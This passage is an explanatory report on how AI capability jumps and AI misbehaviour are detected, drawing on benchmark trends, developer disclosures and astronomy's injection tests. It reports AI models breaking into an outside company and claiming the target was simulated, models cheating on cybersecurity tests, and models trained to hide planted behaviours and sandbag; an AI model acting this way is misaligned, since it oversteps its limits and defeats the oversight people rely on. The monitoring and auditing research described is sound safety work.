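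A single number can also hide a jump in one skill. For example, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

METR measures AI capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take people. A model with a "time horizon" of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the usual estimate that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and notes that the tasks come mainly from software and research engineering.

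The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability scores account for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. By their formula, the recent growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to task length doubling about every four months.

### How many months of data are needed

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was tested on a quarter of the available benchmarks. At some point capability began to grow twice as fast. The method fitted two straight lines, chose where they met, and reported an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

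With moderate noise, the paper's method detected the change within two to three months if all models accelerated. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If growth doubles from 0.55 units a year to 1.1, the gap between the new trend and the old one grows by 0.55 units a year. With random scatter of 0.05 units, an example value in the paper, the gap reaches twice the scatter after 2.2 months.

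In the simulations, noise affected detection time the most. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration mattered little, perhaps because the fit needs data from several new models however fast they improve.

The method is fast, but it often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the conditions. If there were a 10 percent chance that a real acceleration had begun, and the method were certain to detect it, an alarm would be correct only about 23 percent of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

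In the real data they found a break in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast. They had set the detection threshold at a factor of two, so their rule would have narrowly missed it. On the published index, growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, although Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Progress on METR's measure also sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI dates that change to October and puts it at only 40 percent. The agreement makes a real acceleration more likely, but the two measures are not independent because both rely heavily on tasks with easily checked answers.

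Ho and colleagues published their analysis in December 2025, about 20 months after the break. Most of that delay occurred because their method did not exist in 2024, not because of noise. A trend test can detect a break as early as theory allows only if someone runs it regularly.

The test also uses a simplified model of acceleration. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the work, points out that a real acceleration might be gradual, with no single breakpoint. A company that tracks only its own best models also has far less data than the simulation assumed.

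### The largest of many departures

An observer who watches many benchmarks will nearly always find one that seems to have jumped. Even if nothing has changed and the benchmarks' errors are independent and normal, the largest upward departure from trend will average about 1.9 standard deviations among 20 benchmarks and about 2.5 among 100.

This is a form of discovery bias, because the benchmark that attracts attention is the one whose score chance raised the most. If the observer repeated that test with new questions, the average departure from trend would be zero. The same bias exaggerates real changes. If a model were truly one standard deviation above trend on all 20 benchmarks, its most impressive result would average 2.9 standard deviations above trend.

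With 20 benchmarks, the chance that at least one exceeds two standard deviations by luck is 37 percent, and with 100 it is 90 percent. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent, the observer would have to raise the threshold to about 2.8 standard deviations for 20 benchmarks, or 3.3 for 100.

Correlated errors reduce this problem but create another. If the errors on every pair of benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, the average largest departure is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 1.3 standard deviations for 20 benchmarks and 1.8 for 100.

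Averaging benchmarks helps much less when their errors are correlated. If each of 20 results has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.22 when the errors are independent and 0.72 when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. A model that suited the testing software, for example, could score higher on every benchmark at once, and a combined index would show a convincing but false jump.

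Selective publication has a similar effect. If a developer ran 20 tests and published only the five best results, those five would average 1.2 standard deviations above trend even with no real improvement. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they do not. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

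Choosing the list of benchmarks before the results arrive would prevent selective publication. Retesting with new questions whenever a benchmark score appears to jump would remove most of the remaining bias.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can't register a spike if models already answer nearly every question correctly. Under the index's formula, an improvement that raises a score from 50 to 73 percent would raise a score of 98 percent to only 99.3. Faulty questions can lower the ceiling further. Understanding AI, a newsletter, estimates that 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent.

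On very hard tests, scores stay near zero while models improve, then climb quickly, so steady progress can look like a sudden jump.

OpenAI's results on cybersecurity challenges in 2025 may be an example. The challenges were "capture-the-flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. dig.watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 27 percent in August to 76 percent by November.

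Steady growth in capability could have produced even this large a rise in scores. If capability had risen by the same amount every three months, the formula would give scores of about 4, 27, 76 and 96 percent in successive quarters. Two scores are not enough to distinguish steady growth from a real acceleration. They also cover only one skill, so they do not show whether the models had improved as much at anything else. OpenAI saw the rise first, in its own tests, and outsiders learned of it from the company.

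Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the new test has no past scores for comparison unless they also run older models on it. New tests also tend to be small. On a test with 20 tasks, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a difference of 20 points between two models could easily be luck.

### The time between tests

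The table shows how much the length of tasks that AI can complete could grow between one test and the next.

| Time between tests | If it doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months | If it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |

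If capability doubles every four months, it can rise 1.7-fold unnoticed between quarterly tests. If progress then became twice as fast, it could rise 2.8-fold. An observer who wanted three test results after the change before believing in it might wait up to nine months.

More frequent tests help only if there is something new to test. Outsiders who test only released models have to wait for the next release, but a developer can test unfinished versions during training. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms, since running 20 benchmarks monthly gives 240 results a year, any of which could look like a jump by chance.

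### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally because it could find and exploit software flaws. To check whether its progress had accelerated, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

The trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic treated as the turning point. Choosing the turning point that gives the largest ratio would introduce the same bias as choosing the luckiest benchmark, so it helps that Anthropic published the whole range. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the new model, which made its score uncertain. An index is therefore likely to be least precise at the top of the scale, where a spike would appear.

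The online essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Anthropic might have entered a period of faster progress. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months ahead at the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year. Later evidence was mixed. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the old trend, according to Anthropic figures quoted in a comment on the essay.

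An observer who followed only the Opus models would have seen no spike. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which makes it more likely that Mythos Preview was an early sign of a real change.

The improvement was most conspicuous in cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from the Cybench benchmark, ten times each, and it solved them every time. Anthropic no longer considers that test informative. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, the score rose from 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 83 percent for Mythos Preview.

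But the model improved outside cybersecurity too. In an external test based on unpublished machine-learning research, it rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The rise in the general index also suggests a broad improvement.

Anthropic's staff saw the jump first, and some of them overestimated it. In the first weeks of internal use, people claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic checked and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had thought. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it followed up only positive claims and so would have missed any contributions that nobody noticed.

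The company interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research had caused the acceleration. It gave outside reviewers more detail than it published. METR, Epoch AI and others had tested the model before its release, so some outsiders knew about the jump before the public did.

### Astra and the August pause

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

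According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence came from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI told the news site Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

"Critical" is a fixed level, so a model could reach it through steady progress. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February. Nobody had measured how far apart the two levels were, so it is unclear whether six months from one to the next was fast.

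At first OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Acting on such weak evidence saves time but makes false alarms more likely. In this case the alarm was correct, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had confirmed that Astra met the definition of Critical.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of these flaws, so it made a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, and in separate expert tests it broke out of a well-protected browser.

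OpenAI also reported large gains in coding. UK AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning, which suggests that the model had improved in other ways too. Cybersecurity may have drawn attention first partly because OpenAI had a test and a formal threshold for it. Nobody would have raised an alarm about an equally large improvement in an unmeasured skill.

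In response to the August finding, the company stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On August 18 it also disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Its largest planned run remained on hold until August 28.

Astra's test results alone do not explain the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons, and *Path to Astra* places the pause after the attack. If the pause had ended by August 18, it must have begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

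### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's experience is evidence against a general acceleration. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

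Even if that explanation is right, the score still departed from the trend. A single high score on a steady trend could be a lasting change, a one-time gain or luck, and later models' scores are needed to tell which. The steady index is also compatible with faster progress at Anthropic or OpenAI. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, detection took longer when only a quarter of models accelerated, and an observer watching only a company whose models were among the other three quarters would have seen no acceleration.

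### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on benchmarks. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. To calculate the loss, they take the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions.

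*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI's losses fell much faster in 2026 than before, which suggests a real acceleration in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan responded for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

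OpenAI's models illustrate the objection. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. At Anthropic's earlier pace, that 22-point gain would take about 19 months. Sina Finance's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a Chinese article about Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

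Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A monitor based on loss would therefore have missed most of the progress that came with reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

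Companies also split text into fragments differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. A developer could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability. They suggest that auditors could catch such tricks.

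Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, though they would prefer one that also restricted new training methods. Without that restriction, companies could keep discovering better methods without using them. If the limit were then lifted or a company broke it, capability could rise suddenly, creating the kind of spike that monitors are trying to detect.

Loss is useful for early detection because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan says that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike a benchmark, loss has no maximum score, although nobody knows how low it can go. Developers could use it as an early warning of gains from pretraining and use capability tests to detect later gains.

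### How long only the developer knows

A capability usually persists once a model has it, unlike a burst of network traffic. A good test will still find it a year later, although a model that recognizes the test might hide it. The length bias that makes brief signals hard to catch therefore does not apply to the capability itself. But the period in which only the developer knows about it can be brief, and during that time the developer can use the capability while everyone else is unprepared for it.

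The length of this period varies widely. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra within a day, although the model may have had the capability for some time before the tests. The public waited almost four months to learn that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

Outside evaluators can easily miss such a period. If it lasts two months and they get access to the developer's newest models for a day every six months, they have a one in three chance of testing during it.

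Competitors may also end the developer's advantage by catching up. Outsiders could then discover the capability in another company's model, even if the first developer never announced it. When Ho and colleagues made their estimates, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or less than five months of progress.

A rule that requires developers to report dangerous capabilities only when they release a model would do little to shorten this period. OpenAI had still not released Astra on September 1, 26 days after concluding that it might be Critical. A duty to report within a few days of an internal finding would give outsiders more time to prepare, but only if the developer had run the right test.

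## Estimating what a detector has missed

To turn a list of detections into an estimate of what exists, an observer needs to know how often the detector catches a real case. If it catches 20 percent of them and has found 12, there are probably about 60. In general,

estimated number of cases = number found ÷ completeness

The observer has to do this calculation separately for loud and quiet cases. Suppose there are 100 loud cases and 900 quiet ones, and a detector finds half of the loud ones and 2 percent of the quiet ones. It will find about 50 loud cases and 18 quiet ones. Dividing each count by the detector's completeness for that type of case, then adding the results, gives the correct total of 1,000. Someone who had tested the detector only on loud cases would divide all 68 by one half and get 136.

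When completeness is low, a small error in measuring it can also cause a large error in the estimated number of cases. If the observer thought the detector caught 1 percent of quiet cases instead of 2 percent, the estimate for quiet cases would double to 1,800.

### Injection tests in astronomy

An *injection test* measures completeness by adding artificial signals to real data and counting how many the detector recovers. NASA's Kepler space telescope looked for *transits*, the small dips in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, 2020) added one artificial planet to the data for each of 146,295 stars and ran Kepler's usual software. The software recovered 45,281 of the artificial planets, or 31 percent.

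That figure is of little use by itself, because the researchers made many of the signals too weak to detect in order to see where detection starts to fail. On average, the software recovered 90 to 95 percent of strong signals.

Recovery rates varied around that average. Among strong signals, recovery was 95 to 96 percent for planets with shorter orbits but 87 to 91 percent for those with the longest, which include orbits of about a year, like the Earth's. Planets were also harder to find around stars whose brightness varied irregularly. Christiansen and colleagues therefore advise measuring completeness over the range of orbits relevant to the question.

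An injection test measures only the losses that occur after the artificial signal enters the data. Christiansen and colleagues added signals to the telescope's images, so their test covered nearly all of the processing. Another method takes less computation because it adds signals to the finished brightness measurements. Researchers used it to run about 600,000 tests on each of roughly 100 stars, but it cannot measure losses from earlier processing.

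Neither method accounts for planets that never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. For a planet like ours, the chance of a suitable alignment is about one in 200. Similarly, adding artificial misbehaviour to an AI developer's logs does not measure how much misbehaviour never reaches the logs.

Completeness also varied considerably between versions of Kepler's software, so each version needed its own test. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) showed that assuming the wrong completeness distorts estimates of how common planets are. An AI monitor likewise needs a new test whenever its instructions or underlying model change.

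LIGO tests its analysts as well as its software. Its staff can push the detectors' mirrors slightly to imitate a passing gravitational wave, as Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) describe in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*. In a *blind injection*, they do this without telling the analysts. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a challenge that could have contained no hidden signals, so the analysts could not assume there was something to find.

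The best-known blind injection was the "Big Dog" of 2010, named after the constellation Canis Major. According to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), the signal was so strong that nearly everyone soon agreed it was either real or an injection. The analysts had to treat it as possibly real, and they put a huge amount of work into analysing it and writing up the results before learning that it was an injection.

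A few blind injections cannot measure completeness precisely. A detector that catches only 5 percent of signals has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test. LIGO's researchers therefore measure sensitivity with large numbers of signals simulated in software, and use blind injections to check whether people reach the right decision.

AI developers need both kinds of test. A test that ended when an alert went off would have counted OpenAI's June 27 alert as a success, even though the on-call staff did not recognize how serious the problem was.

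### Planted behaviours in AI models

The nearest AI equivalent is to train a model to misbehave in a known way and ask an auditor to find out what is wrong with it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of these models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

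An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations. The best extra tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

Success depended heavily on how often a behaviour appeared. The investigator reliably identified behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery. It rarely noticed that some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, because it had no reason to pose as one. A tool that made those models write the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

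The success rate also depended on how the problems were planted, averaging 51.3 percent across tools for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 percent for the hardest. If an audit of many models correctly found problems in five of them, the estimated total would be about 10 affected models at the higher rate and about 23 at the lower.

Human auditors are harder to test repeatedly because they remember the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a single team of auditors and ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. It concludes that this sample was too small to estimate a detection rate. It also warns that a technique that works once researchers know which models did badly on purpose might not have worked before they knew.

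The same approach can test an AI system that audits documents. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports planting 450 errors, three in each document, and scoring the auditor on 180 of them. The auditor was least likely to find the most plausible errors, and it reported errors that did not exist. The experiment used one model and one run per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Whether planted cases are too easy

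The main objection to these tests is that planting a behaviour can leave clues that a natural one would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after this training often revealed the subject, even when the model was reading unrelated text. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's broad purpose and over 30 times as good at identifying its details.

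Some simpler clues come from how a test case was made. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" could expose a planted fact, because of the way the training documents were written. Similarly, some puzzling features of LIGO's Big Dog signal came from the slightly outdated software that the injection team had used to create it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained other models to imitate the first group's answers.

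A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models but 16.3 percent of the time in the imitators. The imitators showed the quirk in their behaviour about as strongly as the originals did, so the difference came from how they had learned it.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that careless training can damage a model's general abilities. One tool, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, worked better on models that had kept more of those abilities. Testing the tool on damaged models would therefore underestimate how well it works on normal ones.

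The best reply to the objection is to plant each behaviour in several ways and report the lowest recovery rate as well as the average. Diluting the training with unrelated material is not enough. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that dilution mostly removed the clues. But in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, dilution made quirks harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four.

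A low detection rate is usually more informative than a high one. An auditor that finds only 22 percent of planted behaviours probably misses many natural ones too, unless the test models were badly damaged. If it found 95 percent of behaviours that researchers had all planted in the same way, we still wouldn't know how well it finds natural ones.

Researchers can also make tests more realistic by starting from real records, as astronomers do. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes real coding sessions in which nothing went wrong and has an auditor continue them for several turns. A developer can also test its monitors on real incidents, as Anthropic did with its break-ins. However, there are few such incidents, and people have already found them, so they may be easier to detect than the rest.

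None of these methods covers a case that nobody has imagined. Before its break-ins came to light, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

### Two independent detectors

With two detectors, an observer can estimate the number of cases without planting any. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what fraction of a second catch is marked. If one detector finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂, and m cases are on both lists, then

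estimated number of cases = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one detector finds 30 cases and another finds 20, with six in common. The second detector found six of the first detector's 30 cases, so its completeness is about 20 percent. Its 20 finds therefore put the estimated total at about 100 cases. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 150 with four shared cases and 75 with eight.

The formula assumes that one detector finding a case does not change the chance that the other will find it. This assumption fails when some cases are louder than others, because both detectors tend to find the same loud cases. The table shows the result if two detectors each find half of the 100 loud cases and 2 percent of the 900 quiet ones in the earlier example.

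| | Cases that exist | Found by each detector | Expected number found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Quiet | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | About 25 |

The formula gives about 180 cases, although there are 1,000. The large overlap makes both detectors seem much more complete than they are. The observer could try to estimate loud and quiet cases separately, but there is about a 70 percent chance that the detectors would have no quiet case in common, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

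Detectors with opposite strengths cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose the second detector instead finds half of the quiet cases and 2 percent of the loud ones. It finds 452 cases, about ten of which the first detector also found, and the estimate rises to about 3,100.

Real auditing tools differ in this way. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator identified a model's habit of giving in to users in 17 of 64 runs using conversation alone, and in 41 when it also had summaries from Petri, a program that puts models through prepared scenarios. But with the summaries, the number of runs in which it identified a concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Using both approaches would find more behaviours, but capture–recapture could give a badly wrong estimate of how many remained.

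The formula works if one of the detectors is equally likely to find every case. Suppose reviewers read a random tenth of all records and recognize every case in them. They would find about 100 of the 1,000 cases. About seven of those would be among the 68 the ordinary detector found, so the estimate would be close to 1,000.

A random sample has to be very large to include rare cases. A random tenth of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July would probably have contained at most one of the six runs with break-ins.

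Anthropic's two searches show why independence matters. The July search found three incidents, and the much larger one found those three and the January case. Anthropic already knew about all four when it began the larger search, so the two searches were not independent. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, but this is not reliable evidence that Anthropic found them all.

### Searches that find nothing

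A search that finds nothing can still limit how common something is. If each record independently has a probability r of containing a case, the chance that n records contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper limit of approximately

r = 3 ÷ n

If a search of 40,000 records finds no cases, the upper limit on their frequency is 7.5 per 100,000. If cases were more common than that, the search would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the detector catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 15 per 100,000, because the search is only as informative as a perfect search of 20,000 records.

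This limit applies to the process that produced the records, and so to similar records in future. For the 40,000 records themselves, the last column of the table gives the largest number of cases they could contain with the detector still having at least a 5 percent chance of missing all of them.

| Share of cases that the detector catches | Upper limit on the rate, per 100,000 records | Upper limit on cases missed in the 40,000 records |
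|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 4 |
| 10% | 75 | 28 |
| 2% | 375 | 148 |

An empty search is therefore weak evidence that there are no quiet cases unless someone has measured how often the detector finds them. That measurement is also uncertain. If a detector finds all ten planted cases, its completeness for cases of that kind could still be as low as 74 percent.

The number of records searched can also mislead, because only records that could have contained a case should count. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. If all of those transcripts could have contained one, the upper limit on their rate would be about 0.6 per 100 million. But a model without internet access could not have broken into an outside company. If only the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged for signs of internet access could have contained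 such a break-in, the limit would be about 33 per 100 million. Both figures assume that Anthropic's search would have caught every case.

### False alarms

When real cases are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is very accurate. In *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias*, Hair (2012) imagines a search that records a million radio signals, ten of them from aliens. A program classifies each signal correctly 99.9 percent of the time. It would flag all or nearly all ten alien signals, but also about 1,000 natural ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

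The same thing happens with Anthropic's 141,006 runs. A detector that catches 99 percent of break-ins and wrongly flags 1 percent of other runs would probably find all six runs with break-ins, but it would also raise about 1,400 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 240 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one run in 24,000.

Someone has to check the alarms individually, because subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the total would not give a reliable count of real cases. The number of false alarms would typically vary by chance by about 37 either way, six times the number of real cases.

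Checking 1,400 alarms may be feasible, since it would take one person about six weeks at ten minutes each. But at that rate, the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's larger search would take more than 700 years, so the company had Claude review them.

If a second automatic check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would cut the 1,400 false alarms to about 14 and would probably keep all six real cases. However, misleading evidence, such as Claude Mythos 5's claims that its target was simulated, could fool both checks.

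Injection tests measure false alarms only if they also include decoys. For Kepler, researchers added 33,978 signals slightly to one side of the target star, to imitate a pair of stars eclipsing each other nearby, and tested whether the software that checked possible planets would reject them. An AI developer could similarly include harmless records that look suspicious, such as those of an authorized security test.

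Audits of AI models need to include models with nothing planted in them, to measure how often the investigator wrongly reports a hidden behaviour. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, so the investigator's success rate doesn't show how often it would accuse a normal model.

### Searching for known patterns or for anything unusual

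A targeted search looks for a pattern that someone has already described, whereas a general search flags whatever departs from normal. Kepler's main search was targeted. It looked for at least three dips in a star's light, so it was not designed to find a planet that passed in front of its star only once. Kipping recommends general searches for alien technology because the Eschatian hypothesis implies that the first civilization detected will probably be atypical and loud, and plausibly short-lived.

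The effort required can differ greatly. Suppose 100,000 records contain ten cases of a known kind and ten of an unknown kind. The table uses invented figures to show the usual trade-off.

| | Targeted search | General search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known cases caught | 90% | 30% |
| Share of unknown cases caught | None | 30% |
| Ordinary records wrongly flagged | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Real cases found | 9 | 6 |
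| False alarms | 10 | 1,000 |

The targeted search needs about two checks for each real case it finds. The general search needs about 335 for each case of the unknown kind, or roughly 56 hours of work at ten minutes per check. That is a lot of work if the new cases are minor, but it is worthwhile if one of them could reveal a serious problem, particularly since investigators can then run a targeted search for more cases like it.

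A targeted search is better when researchers know the pattern and want to estimate how many more cases exist. It is also much easier to test, because they can plant examples of the pattern. A general search is more useful for a new type of AI system, or after a change that could have introduced unfamiliar failures. Researchers can't plant examples of every possible anomaly, so a general search that finds nothing gives only a weak upper limit on how many anomalies exist.

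A general search is also biased towards loud cases, since it looks for the records that differ most from the others. It can miss a serious behaviour because that behaviour is common. For example, a program that learned what was normal from UK AISI's cybersecurity tests might not treat cheating as unusual, because all the models sometimes tried it.

Investigators can compromise between the two approaches by looking for a known pattern across a wider range of values, as Lorimer's team did when it searched for radio pulses with far more dispersion than usual. This takes more computing and produces more false alarms than a narrower search, but far fewer false alarms than flagging everything unusual.

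### What to do after a first detection

Someone who has just learned of a first detection should take these steps in order:

1. Stop any continuing harm, and preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, the model version and its settings before changing anything, and suspend automatic deletion of older records. Keep data that filters have rejected as well.
2. Check that the detection is real. Ask how many records the detector examined and how often it raises false alarms, then look for evidence from a source that does not depend on it.
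3. Write down how the case came to light. Record who was watching, what they were measuring, how far the signal exceeded the detection threshold, and whether a tip or an earlier incident prompted the search.
4. Define what will count as another case before looking for one. Include failed attempts and milder versions, or record them separately.
5. Work out whether the same detector would have noticed a case that was a tenth as strong, lasted a tenth as long or happened somewhere else. If it would not, the absence of such cases so far means very little.
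6. Run a targeted search of stored records, starting with those most like the first case and then widening the search. Note which records are missing and which could never have contained a case.
7. Test the detector with planted cases of several strengths, created in several ways. Add decoys and some untouched records, and do not tell the people who respond to alarms.
8. Have people read a random sample of records in full. If the behaviour is too rare for this to work, use a second detector that relies on different evidence, and treat any capture–recapture estimate with caution.
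9. Estimate the number of loud and quiet cases separately, and give an upper limit for any group in which the search found nothing. Leave the first case out of calculations of typical strength, as Macquart and Ekers recommend for the Lorimer burst.
10. Run a general search if an unfamiliar kind of failure could be serious enough to justify the false alarms. If it finds one, go back to step 4 for the new kind.
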